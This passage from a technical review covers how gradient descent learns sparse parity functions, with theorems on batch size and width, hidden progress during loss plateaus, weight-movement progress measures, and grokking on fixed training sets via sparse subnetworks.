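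Training can also create the necessary bias. The gradient on the bias is a coefficient of order k, which is nonzero for odd k, so a trainable bias that starts at zero moves away from zero. But for an all-ones neuron, the bias must reach a magnitude of 1 before the other weights receive any signal.

### From one gradient step to a trained network

Finding S in a gradient is only part of learning, since the network must also end up computing the parity. Barak and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network trained with the hinge loss gets there under the following conditions, where ε is the loss to reach:

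- k is even, n is odd, and n is at least of order k⁴, up to a logarithm.
- Every incoming weight starts at +1 or −1 at random. Each neuron has a twin with the same incoming weights and bias but the opposite outgoing weight, so the network initially outputs 0 on every input.
- The width is at least of order k·2ᵏ·log(k/ε), which does not depend on n.
- Each batch has on the order of nᵏ·log(n/ε) fresh examples.
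- The learning rate and weight decay follow a particular schedule.

The number of steps is then polynomial in n, the width and 1/ε.

The first step finds the relevant bits. When the output is 0, the derivative of the hinge loss is −y, the same as for the correlation loss, so the single-neuron calculation applies. Changing some weights from +1 to −1 changes the signs of the coefficients but not their sizes, so every neuron has the same gap as majority. The weight decay in this step is 1, which erases the starting weights and leaves only a multiple of the gradient. With the theorem's learning rate and no sampling noise, the weights on relevant bits become ±1/(2k), and those on irrelevant bits are (k − 1)/(n − k) times as large. For k = 2 and n = 51, the sizes are 0.25 for relevant bits and about 0.005 for irrelevant ones.

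After the first step, training changes only the outgoing weights. The loss is a convex function of those weights, so standard results guarantee that SGD approaches the best combination of the available neurons. To show that a good combination exists, the proof uses neurons whose weights on the relevant bits all have the same sign, because their output depends on the sum of the relevant bits plus a little noise. A random neuron starts with the same sign on all k relevant bits with probability 2¹⁻ᵏ, so the width must be of order 2ᵏ.

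The extra factor of k in the width comes from the biases, which make the ReLUs switch on at different values of the sum. The parity alternates between +1 and −1 as that sum increases, so a weighted sum of ReLUs needs several switching points to follow it. The biases all lie between −1 and 1, so they don't affect the first gradient and don't extend the theorem to odd k.

The batch is about n times larger than it needs to be to identify the relevant bits. Each irrelevant weight may be small, but there are n − k of them, and their random contributions add up to roughly √n times a single one. The sampling error per weight must therefore be √n times smaller, which takes n times as many examples. The condition that n be large compared with k⁴ similarly keeps the combined effect of the irrelevant weights small, even without sampling error.

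The theorem doesn't cover many cases where training works in practice. Barak and colleagues also trained networks successfully with odd k, with Gaussian and uniform starting weights, with batches as small as a single example, and with other activation functions and losses. In those runs, unlike in the theorem, the hidden layer kept learning after the first step.

### Random starting weights and small batches

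Extending the theorem to Gaussian weights would require proving that threshold functions with random weights have a large enough gap. This requires showing that the Fourier coefficients of order k − 1 are not too small. Few such results exist, although proving that Fourier coefficients are small is relatively easy.

Barak and colleagues instead measured the gaps for n = 15, which is small enough to sum over all 32,768 inputs. They compared the largest gradient on any relevant bit with the largest on any irrelevant bit. A positive difference is a weaker condition than the Fourier gap, because it identifies only one relevant bit. For both uniform and Gaussian weights, a non-negligible share of random neurons had a difference comparable to majority's. A network with many neurons probably contains some of these, but measurements at n = 15 don't show how the share changes as n grows.

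This is compatible with Shoshani and Shamir's result that gradient descent from Gaussian weights fails on long parities. Their upper bound on the average squared coefficient, 6·e^(−k/4), exceeds 1 for sets of up to seven bits, so it does not restrict the low-order coefficients that matter for small k.

A single batch of 128 examples is far too small to show which bits are relevant in a (51,4)-parity, but errors from different batches partly cancel. If the weights stayed where they started, adding up the gradients from 13,000 such batches would be as good as computing one gradient on 1.7 million examples. In real training, the weights move between batches, so later gradients are computed for a slightly different neuron. Barak and colleagues suspect that this drift is why training times grow faster than expected at larger n. But the drift can also help. In a network with a single sine-shaped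 neuron, the gap started somewhat below majority's and grew during training. Barak and colleagues prove convergence for any batch size only for an idealized network that multiplies linear functions together.

### Sign gradient descent

A different update rule can remove the extra factor of n. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, train a two-layer network with sign gradient descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry and ignores its size. Their version also replaces small entries by zero. With a learning rate η and a weight decay of η per step, the update for each incoming weight is

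w ← (1 − η)w + η·s,

where s is +1 if the loss falls as the weight increases, −1 if it rises, and 0 if the gradient entry is smaller than a threshold.

The network has no biases, and its activation function is zᵏ instead of the ReLU. The incoming weights start at ±1, and the outgoing weights are fixed at random values of ±1. Under the correlation loss, the gradient for bit j depends on the average of y·xⱼ·k(w·x)ᵏ⁻¹. If bit j is relevant, y·xⱼ is the product of the other k − 1 relevant bits. In the expansion of (w·x)ᵏ⁻¹, this product has the coefficient (k − 1)! times the product of the corresponding weights, so the gradient initially has size k!. If bit j is irrelevant, y·xⱼ contains k + 1 different bits, but each term of (w·x)ᵏ⁻¹ contains at most k − 1. The population gradient on irrelevant bits is therefore exactly zero for both odd and even k.

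The threshold is a tenth of k!, so with a good enough estimate, s is 0 for every irrelevant bit. What happens to the relevant bits depends on the neuron:

- In about half of the neurons, the outgoing weight equals the product of the starting signs of the relevant weights. There s has the same sign as each relevant weight, so a weight of 1 becomes (1 − η) + η = 1 and stays where it is.
- In the other half, the update pushes the relevant weights toward zero, and they shrink even faster than the irrelevant ones.

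After (k + 1)·log(n)/η steps, every weight is below n^(−(k+1)) except the relevant weights in the first half of the neurons. With k = 3, n = 50 and η = 0.1, that takes about 157 steps.

The remaining neurons together compute the parity through an algebraic identity. For k = 2 it is

2(x₁ + x₂)² − 2(x₁ − x₂)² = 8x₁x₂.

For general k, the network needs roughly equal numbers of neurons with each of the 2ᵏ sign patterns on the relevant bits. The theorem guarantees this when the width is at least of order 5ᵏ.

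The noise at the start of training determines the batch size. With ±1 weights, w·x typically has size √n, so a single example's contribution to the gradient is of order n^((k−1)/2), while the signal is k!. Averaging over about nᵏ⁻¹ examples, up to logarithms, brings the noise below the signal. The proof by Barak and colleagues requires the noise to be smaller still, but here the threshold removes it from the irrelevant weights altogether. Later batches of the same size give more accurate signs because the irrelevant weights have shrunk and add less noise.

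The table compares the two theorems for fixed k and ε, leaving out logarithms. The totals are from Kou and colleagues, who write d for n.

| | Barak and colleagues | Kou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | ReLU | zᵏ |
| Relevant bits | even k | any k ≥ 2 |
| Batch | nᵏ | nᵏ⁻¹ |
| Total examples | nᵏ⁺¹ | nᵏ⁻¹ |
| Total queries | nᵏ⁺² | nᵏ |

Kou and colleagues count the derivative with respect to one weight on one example as one query with a constant amount of noise. A network of width m therefore makes m·n queries per example. For fixed k, the width does not grow with n, so nᵏ⁻¹ examples amount to about nᵏ queries. This matches the SQ lower bound's dependence on n up to logarithmic factors, but the factor exponential in k remains.

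The match also relies on several choices that fit the task. The exponent in the activation function is k, so the experimenter has to know how many bits are relevant. Sign gradient descent treats each input coordinate separately, and Kou and colleagues acknowledge that it may work less well if the data come in an unknown coordinate system. They also expect the proof to be difficult to extend to ReLU networks. The network is also less useful as a testbed because its activation function largely determines the mechanism in advance, leaving less to discover.

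### More neurons for less precision

Both theorems keep the width independent of n and compensate with large batches. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, study how far additional neurons can replace precision. In their construction, each neuron responds to a pool of s bits instead of all n. It applies tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, to the scaled sum of its pool plus a bias. The bias makes the construction work for both odd and even k.

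The gradient for relevant bit i is large when the neuron's pool contains the other k − 1 relevant bits. For a pool of s bits, this gradient is of order s^(−(k−1)/2), because only the bits in the pool influence the neuron. Smaller pools therefore give a stronger signal, but more of them are needed to ensure that the right bits occur together in at least one. With n = 50 and k = 3, going from a single pool of 50 bits to pools of 10 raises the signal about fivefold and so reduces the number of examples needed about 25-fold. However, every pair of bits must share a pool. There are 1,225 pairs and each pool covers 45, so at least 28 neurons are needed.

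In general, one round of gradients can identify S with (n/s)ᵏ⁻¹ neurons, up to a logarithmic factor and a factor that depends on k. Singh and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound for learners that leave their hidden weights unchanged whenever all reported gradients are zero. The bound applies to effective width, roughly the number of independent functions needed to approximate all the hidden neurons. A thousand copies of the same neuron have an effective width of 1. In the nearly tight version of the bound, neurons that differ only in the signs of their weights also count as one, because for a parity their gradients have the same sizes.

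If a learner sees N fresh examples and its gradient errors shrink like 1/√N, these results imply that N times the effective width must be of order nᵏ⁻¹. This is an approximation because it treats the neurons as fixed while the examples accumulate. The experiments used k = 3 and 5 to 11 bits. The effective width, summed over all training steps until the network succeeded, grew roughly like n², as predicted. But this range of n is narrow, and the measurement gives only an upper bound on the effective width.

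### Inputs that are not uniform

The calculations so far assume fair and independent bits, but other input distributions can make the gradients much larger. Suppose the bits are independent but each has an average of ½ instead of 0, so it is +1 three quarters of the time. For k = 3, the correlation between the label and a relevant bit is then the average of the other two relevant bits' product, which is ¼. For an irrelevant bit, it is the average of a product of four bits, which is 1/16. A few hundred examples are enough to tell these apart, and training no longer depends on the neurons to create a signal. But single bits now predict the label, so the task has lost the property that made it interesting. Barak and colleagues chose uniform inputs for this reason, after earlier proofs of learnability had used distributions that leak information about the relevant bits.

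Changing how inputs are selected can also make the gradients larger on irrelevant bits than on relevant ones. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, select inputs so that a simpler parity on other bits agrees with the label on a fraction λ of them, where λ is more than one half. The true parity still determines every label. The selection adds a term to each gradient, equal to 2λ − 1 times the gradient that would result if the simpler parity were the label. For an all-ones neuron with n = 51, a true parity of four bits and a misleading parity of two, the gradients on the two misleading bits are larger than those on the four relevant bits once λ exceeds about 51%.

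Qiu and colleagues found that the misleading parity delayed two-layer networks of width 100 in learning the true one, and that the delay was longer when the misleading parity had fewer bits. The delay changed little as λ increased to a certain level and then rose steeply, but the networks eventually learned the true parity even at 99% agreement. A testbed with selected or naturally occurring inputs may therefore contain easier rules its designer did not intend, and a network can learn those first.

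### Checking a task before training

Gradient descent can learn a boolean task in which no single bit correlates with the label if the hidden neurons' early gradients differ between relevant and irrelevant bits by more than the sampling noise. Uniform sparse parity meets this condition only for small k.

For other tasks, a designer who knows the rule can measure the gradient signal before training. The designer computes the gradients at several random starting points, averaging over as many examples as the training run would use, then repeats the calculation with randomly shuffled labels to see how large the gradients would be from noise alone. If the gradients for the relevant bits do not stand out from that noise in any neuron, training on that many examples is unlikely to get started unless the weights drift to a place where the signal is stronger.

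## Progress that loss and accuracy do not show

With small batches, the gradient signal on the relevant bits is much weaker than the sampling noise, so a network needs many steps before its weights on those bits are large enough to affect its predictions. Until then, accuracy stays near 50% and the loss barely moves. Barak and colleagues found that the weights change steadily during this period, which they call hidden progress. Several of their experiments test a simpler explanation for the late success, that training finds the relevant bits by luck.

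### Which networks learn, and which show a plateau

The experiments use fifteen configurations. Six are two-layer perceptrons with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden neurons and either ReLU or zᵏ as the activation function. Eight are single neurons with an oscillating activation function, such as a zigzag or a sine. One such neuron can compute a parity because the label alternates as the sum of the relevant bits increases. For k = 3, sums of 3, 1, −1 and −3 have labels +1, −1, +1 and −1. The last configuration is the PolyNet, which multiplies k linear functions of the input.

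As described in the first section, at least a fifth of runs reached full accuracy for every n and k tried. This also held for every combination of eleven batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three distributions of starting weights and three loss functions. The experiments covered 13,365 settings in all, each with the best of four learning rates and a test on 8,192 inputs. With large enough batches, nearly all runs succeeded.

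Perceptrons with only k hidden neurons, the fewest that can represent the parity, met the same standard only with batches of 16 or more. So did a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, which received the bits as a sequence. The transformer also needed Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. It learned only a few small cases with plain SGD.

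In most configurations, the error stayed flat for a long time and then dropped quickly. The exceptions were the zᵏ perceptrons with 100 or 1,000 neurons, whose error began to fall immediately and fell faster with more neurons or larger batches. Barak and colleagues don't know why. ReLU networks kept their plateaus at every batch size. A plateau therefore depends on the network and its training as well as on the task.

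### Could it be luck?

The rival explanation is random search, in which noise in the gradients pushes the weights around until they happen to land near a solution, and the loss then falls quickly. This would produce the same flat curve and sudden drop, but the network would make no progress while the curve was flat.

The training times are hard to reconcile with a random search through the weights. The probability that random weights come close to a sparse parity shrinks exponentially in n, so a random search should take exponentially long. On small problems, the measured times instead grew like a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. Nothing in the networks or their starting weights favours functions of few bits.

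A random search through sets of k bits would have about the right scaling of training time, but the wrong distribution of times across runs. If every step has the same chance of success, the first step is the most likely time to succeed, and 0.7% of runs, or about 7,000 in a million, finish within a hundredth of the median time. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials and saw no successes near the start, although some runs took far longer than the median.

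This result is less decisive than it looks, since a network that found S by luck might still need a fixed number of steps to build up its weights, which would also rule out very early successes. But if the network were doing a memoryless search, its training time should depend mainly on the random batches it receives, not on its initial weights. Barak and colleagues found instead that training times were similar when they restarted from the same initial weights with different batches, and very different when they changed the initial weights.

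Their fourth observation is that beyond a certain n, which depended on the configuration, training times grew faster than the power law fitted to small n. The time needed to test random sets of k bits would instead keep growing at nearly the same power of n. Widening the network also doesn't speed up training the way running many independent searches would.

These observations, made without looking inside the network, make random search implausible, but many different processes with memory would fit them. Finding out what changes during the plateau requires examining the weights.

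### Measuring how far the weights have moved

The most direct way to see progress that the loss does not show is to plot every incoming weight of a neuron and mark those on the relevant bits. Barak and colleagues did this for a single sine neuron and for a perceptron with ten hidden neurons. The relevant weights grew gradually while the loss stayed flat, and the loss began to fall only once these weights were larger than all the irrelevant ones.

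This comparison requires knowing S. They also propose a single number that does not:

ρ(t) = the largest value of |wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(0)| over all incoming weights.

The formula uses the current and initial weights but not the rule that determines the label. It takes the largest change in any weight, and the gradient signal makes it likely that this change will eventually be at a relevant bit.

The reason is that drift grows faster than diffusion. While the weights have moved so little that the population gradient is still close to its initial value, each step moves a weight by a small constant amount plus random noise. After t steps, the constant amounts add up to a drift proportional to t, while the noise adds up to a diffusion proportional only to √t.

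The (51,4)-parity from the previous section gives an idea of the numbers. For a neuron with all weights at 1 and batches of 128, the drift on a relevant bit is about 0.0011η per step, where η is the learning rate, and the noise is about 0.06η. If there were no drift at all, the largest of 51 such random movements would typically be about 2.5 times the size of an average one. Holding the gradient at its initial value gives:

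| Steps | Drift of a relevant weight | Largest movement from noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1η | 5η |
| 18,000 | 21η | 21η |
| 100,000 | 115η | 49η |

For the first several thousand steps, ρ would look much the same whether or not the network was learning. Later, it would grow in proportion to t if there was a signal and to √t if there was none. Barak and colleagues compared real training with training on noise, and the ρ curves clearly differed even while the loss was flat in both.

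A high value of ρ means little without such a comparison, because any network with a nonzero learning rate moves away from its starting point. The measure also does not use S, so it cannot be used to distinguish movement towards the intended rule from movement towards some other one. If the inputs contain an easier misleading parity, like the one in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, ρ should rise as the network learns that parity first. Memorizing a fixed training set also moves the weights.

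### A plateau that can be calculated

For ordinary networks, nobody has derived the whole course of training. Barak and colleagues could do so for a simplified PolyNet, called a disjoint PolyNet, in which each factor receives its own part of the input. They divide the n bits into k blocks of n′ = n/k bits, and the network's output is

f(x) = (w₁·x₁) × (w₂·x₂) × … × (wₖ·xₖ),

where xᵢ stands for the bits in block i and wᵢ for their weights.

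The analysis assumes that every block contains exactly one relevant bit. For n = 30, this is true of 1,000 of the 4,060 candidate sets when k = 3, but of fewer than 3% when k = 6. The assumption also removes a problem that ordinary networks have to solve, since two factors can never pick out the same bit.

Under the correlation loss, the average of −y·f(x) is easy to compute. The label is the product of one relevant bit per block, so y·f(x) is a product of k terms, each of which is a relevant bit times the weighted sum of its block. The blocks are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages. Within a block, every irrelevant bit averages to zero, which leaves only the weight uᵢ on the relevant bit. The loss is therefore

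−u₁u₂…uₖ.

The irrelevant weights do not appear in it, so their population gradient is zero and they stay where they started. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. If all of them start at 1, they remain equal, and in the limit of very small steps their common value u obeys

du/dt = uᵏ⁻¹.

For k ≥ 3, dividing both sides by uᵏ⁻¹ and integrating from u = 1 gives

t = (1 − u^(−(k−2))) / (k − 2), or u = (1 − (k − 2)t)^(−1/(k−2)).

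The weight becomes infinite at time 1/(k − 2), when the error reaches zero. For k = 3, the solution is u = 1/(1 − t), so the weight takes half of the total time to grow from 1 to 2, and has reached only 10 when 90% of the time has passed. The larger the weights are, the faster they grow. (For k = 2, growth is exponential and the weight never becomes infinite, so the result does not apply.)

To see when the error starts to fall, consider the sign of one factor. It equals the factor's relevant bit unless the irrelevant terms have the opposite sign and add up to more than u. Together, these terms have a typical size of √n′. Let p be the probability that their sum is smaller than u in absolute value. A factor then has the wrong sign with probability (1 − p)/2, and the network is wrong whenever an odd number of factors are, which gives an error of

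½ − ½pᵏ.

The error is 49% when pᵏ = 0.02. With k = 3, this requires p = 0.27 and a weight u of about 0.35√n′, so even a slight improvement over guessing requires a weight that grows with the size of the block. The exponent k makes the delay longer, because when each factor is right somewhat more often than not, their product is right barely more than half the time.

Treating the irrelevant terms as normally distributed, we can calculate how much of the total training time has passed when the error drops below 49%:

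| Bits per block | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 42% | 83% | 99.4% |
| 100 | 71% | 96% | 99.96% |
| 400 | 86% | 99% | 99.998% |

The theorem of Barak and colleagues describes this pattern for large n. It shows that the share of the time remaining once the error starts to move is at most of order n′^(1−k/2). The claim that nearly all the time passes before the error moves is therefore asymptotic. For k = 3, the remaining share shrinks only like 1/√n′, and with 300 bits it is still more than a quarter. The theorem also covers random starting weights if the product of the relevant weights is positive, as it is for half of all starts.

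The theorem concerns the error, not the loss, which is −uᵏ and falls throughout training. With k = 3 and 100 bits per block, the loss falls from −1 to −8 in the first half of training, while the error only falls to 49.8%. But the outputs are typically about 1,000 in size, so the loss measured on a batch of 128 examples fluctuates by almost 90. An experimenter would have to average over many more examples to notice a decrease of 7.

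The convergence proof for any batch size, mentioned in the previous section, is for this network. It requires a learning rate that adapts to the weights, and it gives an upper bound on the number of steps of order n′²ᵏ⁻¹, up to logarithmic factors. The bound is loose. For n = 30 and k = 3 it comes to more than 17 million steps, whereas the ordinary PolyNet learned parities of that size within 100,000.

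### From description to prediction

Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as any function of the training state that helps predict the time remaining until success. This definition is easy to satisfy, since only a memoryless process has no progress measure. They point out that even a program that tests candidate sets in a fixed order has one, the number of sets it has tested so far.

In the disjoint PolyNet, weight movement predicts the remaining training time exactly. From the solution above, that time is u^(−(k−2))/(k − 2), or 1/u for k = 3. The irrelevant weights do not move, so ρ equals u − 1, and anyone who knows ρ, k and the starting value can calculate when training will end.

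Barak and colleagues show that ρ rises during the plateau in ordinary networks, but they do not describe its dynamics or report how accurately its value halfway through predicts when a run will succeed. Because no runs succeed early, the number of elapsed steps already gives some information about the time left, so a useful measure would have to predict better than the step count alone.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, come closer to a quantitative test. They trained a perceptron 40 times on a fixed training set of 40-bit inputs, with three relevant bits. (They describe the label as an AND of the three bits, presumably by mistake, since they call the task sparse parities.) For each checkpoint (a saved copy of the network), they computed 14 general statistics of the weights, such as norms and variances. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which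 assigns each checkpoint to one of a few discrete states and estimates how training moves between them.

A linear regression on the share of checkpoints that a run spent in each state explained 96% of the variance in the time to reach 90% validation accuracy. However, the shares come from the complete run, and a run that succeeds late will almost inevitably spend more of its checkpoints in the states that precede success. Hu and colleagues state that they are not forecasting from earlier time steps.

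Their finding that slow and fast runs diverged early is more useful for prediction. After fitting the training set, the fast runs went directly to a state with a smaller weight norm, while the slow runs first passed through a state with a larger norm. An experimenter could see this difference before validation accuracy improved. A regression on the same 40 runs does not show whether the difference would predict the timing of new runs.

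Forecasts made during training are noticeably less accurate. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) predicts the time until grokking from spectral entropy, which is high when a spectrum is spread evenly over many components and low when a few dominate. The prediction explained 54% of the variance in the remaining time, with a median error of 21%. The 95% interval for a single run was about ±6,000 steps. On average, the prediction error first fell below 20% about 12,000 steps before grokking, or roughly half of the training budget. The fit used only runs that grokked, so it does not estimate whether a given run will grok.

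### Measures that transfer and measures that do not

Researchers usually derive a progress measure from the trained network's mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability. This can explain a run afterwards, but only if training has succeeded and someone has understood the result. Measuring weight movement requires neither, so it would be more widely useful if it worked on other tasks.

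Parameter movement is a poor measure of progress on at least one closely related task. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) uses a parity-matching task, in which the network decides whether two integers have the same parity (both even or both odd). The movement of the parameters levelled off early in training, long before test performance improved. A measure of how strongly the network amplified its features changed only at about the same time as the test loss. A third measure, restricted loss, began to fall only about 50 epochs (passes through the training set) before the test loss changed. These runs used a fixed training set, and the researchers selected them for a clear plateau, so they are not a direct test of online sparse parity. But they show that a quantity that rises steadily in one parity task can be nearly useless as a measure of progress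 in another.

*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) looks for task-independent measures and includes (40,3)-parity among its test cases. It separates what the hidden layer represents from how the output layer uses that representation, in both a perceptron with 1,000 hidden neurons and a transformer. The printed formula for the perceptron has no biases, but ReLU networks need them when k is odd. The trained network therefore presumably had hidden biases, and a replication would need them too.

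A sudden jump can also come from how the network is scored. Ma (2026), in *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning*, trained transformers on strings of 11 bits to output the parity of the first bit, of the first two bits, and so on, plus a constant. The main score counted an input as correct only if all 12 outputs were right. Twenty epochs before this score first reached 80%, it averaged 39% over 16 runs, while the individual outputs were already right 89% of the time. Much of the apparent jump came from requiring 12 correct answers at once. This cannot explain the jump in sparse parity, where the network has only one output and the accuracy of that output stays flat before the jump.

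After first reaching 80%, every one of Ma's runs also fell below 50% and recovered at least once. A measure that predicts the first success might therefore not predict whether the network still works at the end of training.

The opposite problem arises when one loss curve covers many tasks. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) introduces hierarchical sparse parity, which combines small parities through NAND gates (these output 0 only if both inputs are 1). In a version without the hierarchy, a network learned many parities that occurred with different frequencies. The loss on each parity dropped sharply, but at different times, so the drop in the total loss was 22.6 times as broad as that of the median task. Someone who saw only the total would think learning was gradual. The loss on each parity can be measured separately because the designers know which parities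 make up the task.

### From moving weights to computed features

Growing weights on the relevant bits don't by themselves show that the network is computing anything useful during the plateau. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to the measure used by Barak and colleagues, among others, in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*. They trained transformers on ten tasks with known algorithms, such as binary addition and shortest paths, using each training example at most once. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read intermediate results, such as the carry bit in addition, from the transformers' internal activity.

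In several tasks, the probes could decode intermediate results while the loss was still stagnant. Naidu and colleagues call these intermediate results quiet features. The probes decoded them better than probes on the same network with random weights did. This control is important because a random network also preserves a lot of information about its input.

To check whether the network used a feature, the researchers erased the direction the probe had found. In 16-bit addition, erasing the carry raised the loss from less than one billionth to 0.03, while erasing a random direction had almost no effect. Erasing another readable feature, the next bit of the first number, made no difference in 16-bit addition but was very damaging in 32-bit addition. A probe can therefore find information that the network does not need. The losses before erasure were close to zero, so the networks had already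 learned the task, and these tests do not show what the features did during the plateau. Many of the quiet features also became harder to read after the loss had dropped, which may mean that the networks had replaced them with something else.

The same method would work for sparse parity, where the natural quantities to probe for are the sum of the relevant bits and the products of some of them. A probe for x₁x₂ in a network learning x₁x₂x₃ would show whether the network builds the parity in stages or computes it from the sum. An experimenter who didn't know S would have to test 1,225 pairs of bits at n = 50, and some probes would appear to succeed by chance.

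### Telling slow learning from failure

A flat curve at 50% accuracy can mean that a network is about to succeed or that it never will. The curve looks the same for a long time whether a perceptron is learning a (50,3)-parity, a perceptron is training on coin-flip labels, or a network without biases is being trained on a parity of an odd number of bits. Someone who stops testing a new boolean task after a fixed number of steps may therefore reject a task that the network would soon have learned.

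For this reason, a testbed needs a known target inside the network as well as a known label. In sparse parity, the target is the set S, and the experimenter can compare the weights on the k bits in S with the weights on the other bits at every checkpoint. In a task with several stages, the intermediate results can serve the same purpose, as the carry does in addition. If a task has no known internal target, the experimenter can fall back on a measure like ρ and compare it with a second run on shuffled labels. This comparison can show that the network is picking up some signal, but not whether it is the intended one.

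Experimenters can also use the reference to test progress measures themselves. They can choose a measure and a prediction rule on some values of n and S, then apply both unchanged to new runs, including runs that fail. Sparse parity suits these tests because small networks train quickly enough for thousands of repetitions. Barak and colleagues used 1,000 runs for each point on their main scaling curves. With only a few runs, it would be hard to distinguish a measure that predicts success from one that merely rises with time.

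## Sparse and dense subnetworks during delayed generalization

When every batch is freshly sampled, chance correlations between irrelevant bits and the label partly cancel across batches. With a fixed training set, the same correlations recur on every pass and push the weights in the same direction each time. Barak and colleagues were the first to report grokking on sparse parity with a fixed training set.

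### Grokking on a fixed sample

They trained a ReLU perceptron with 100 hidden neurons, using different sample sizes and amounts of weight decay. With a large sample, the network did about as well on new inputs as on its training set. With a very small one, training failed. With intermediate sample sizes, the network fitted its training set, stayed near chance on new inputs for a long time, and then improved abruptly. Stronger weight decay let it generalize from smaller samples, but too much made training fail.

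This delay is possible because a sample can be large enough to determine S but too small to identify it from averages. About 20 examples are enough to determine three relevant bits, but identifying them from the gradient takes far more. For the neuron with 51 inputs and a bias of −6 described earlier, the gradient on each relevant bit has size 0.0047. In a sample of 1,000 examples, accidental correlations add an error of about 0.014 to each gradient entry. The error is three times the signal, and further passes over the same sample do not reduce it.

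Training continues after the network has fitted every label. Under the hinge loss, an example contributes no gradient when y·f(x) is at least 1. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, and with them the outputs, until y·f(x) falls back below 1 for some examples and they contribute again. Gradient updates therefore constantly restore what weight decay removes, but not necessarily in the same neurons.

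### The experiment by Merrill and colleagues

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained a wider network, with 1,000 hidden ReLU neurons, on (40,3)-parity to find out which neurons produce the predictions before and after the jump. They used 1,000 training examples, the hinge loss, and SGD with batch size 32, learning rate 0.1 and weight decay 0.01. They repeated the training five times with new training sets and starting weights, but always tested on the same 100 inputs.

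This network has 42,000 weights and biases. Since it has as many hidden neurons as there are examples, it could generally fit any set of labels by adjusting its outgoing weights alone. It showed clear grokking. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* repeated the setup with 20 runs, which on average reached perfect training accuracy at epoch 70 and perfect test accuracy at epoch 137. An epoch has 32 steps, so the average gap was more than 2,000 steps.

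At each checkpoint, Merrill and colleagues looked for the active subnetwork:

1. Sort the hidden neurons by the size of their incoming weights.
2. Keep only the first neuron, then the first two, then the first three, and so on, and record the sign of the output each time.
3. Stop at the first number of neurons for which these signs match the full network's predictions on every input in a given set.

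That number is the effective sparsity, so a lower value means a sparser network. The procedure compares the reduced network with the full one without using the true labels, so it works equally well whether or not the network generalizes.

The result depends on the order in which the procedure keeps neurons. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the network computes the same function, but the neuron moves up in that order. Weight decay reduces this problem over time, because the sum of squared weights is smallest when a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are of similar size. But early in training, all 1,000 incoming norms are about the same, so the order is close to arbitrary, and a different order might reveal a much smaller sufficient group. The effective sparsity before grokking is therefore only an upper bound on the number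 of neurons needed for the predictions.

### Effective sparsity over time

Effective sparsity fell by orders of magnitude, to between six and eight neurons, as test accuracy rose. Merrill and colleagues could see the drop using only training inputs, even though training accuracy was already perfect. They found the same pattern with a weight decay of 0.001 and with k = 4. They attribute the drop to weight decay, which becomes the main influence on the weights once the training loss is near zero.

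A smooth decay could produce much of the drop, even though it looks like a sudden reorganization. Suppose every training example has an output of size 1, and each unneeded neuron adds a random amount of typical size c. Removing r of these neurons changes an output by about c√r, and the largest change among 1,000 examples is about 3.2 times that. The predictions stay the same as long as 3.2·c·√r is below 1. In a network of 1,000 neurons, halving c from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the number that can be removed from about 240 to about 980, so the number that must be kept falls from about 760 to about 20.

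A neuron's contribution is the product of its incoming and outgoing weights, so it halves when both shrink by 30%. In the standard implementation of weight decay, the settings above shrink each weight by 0.1% per step unless the gradient restores it, so contributions can halve within about 11 epochs. Requiring agreement on every input makes this gradual change look abrupt. An experimenter could check for this by also plotting how many neurons are needed to match 90% or 99% of the predictions.

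### Norm growth

The second measurement tracks three groups of neurons over the run: those in the final active subnetwork, all the others, and a random control group of the same size as the final subnetwork. The groups had similar average norms until shortly before the jump in test accuracy. The final subnetwork's average norm then grew rapidly, while the norms of most other neurons slowly decayed. Plots of individual neurons show that those with the largest norms during the fitting phase grew slightly at first and then shrank towards zero.

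Although sparsity usually goes with small weights, growing weights make the network sparser here because only a few neurons grow. The output is a sum over all neurons, and its sign depends on the largest terms. If both the incoming and the outgoing weights of six neurons triple, their contributions grow ninefold. The network is then sparse in practice even if the other 994 neurons are nonzero, as long as their sum is too small to change the sign.

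Part of the norm result follows from how Merrill and colleagues chose the groups. They defined the final subnetwork as the neurons with the largest incoming weights at the end of training. If all groups start with similar norms, this group has to grow relative to the others at some point. The random control group doesn't remove this effect, because it was not selected for large final norms. The timing is informative because the neurons pulled ahead just before test accuracy improved, when they could have done so early, during the fitting phase, or long after the improvement.

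### Agreement with the full network

For the third measurement, Merrill and colleagues ran the final sparse group and its complement separately and counted how often each one's predictions matched the full network's on the 100 test inputs. Around the jump in accuracy, the sparse group came to match the full network on all 100. The complement's agreement fell after the jump.

With 100 inputs, the agreement between two unrelated predictors can easily range from 40% to 60%, so small differences between the curves mean little. Perfect agreement on 100 inputs is also compatible with disagreement on up to about 3% of all inputs. The test set is large enough, though, to detect one important kind of error. If the sparse group computed a wrong function of the three relevant bits alone, it would be wrong on at least one eighth of all inputs, and the chance that 100 random inputs would miss this is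 about two in a million. Errors that depend on irrelevant bits could be rarer and be missed. A replication need not have this limit, since an experimenter can generate as many new inputs as needed.

### Testing the word "competition"

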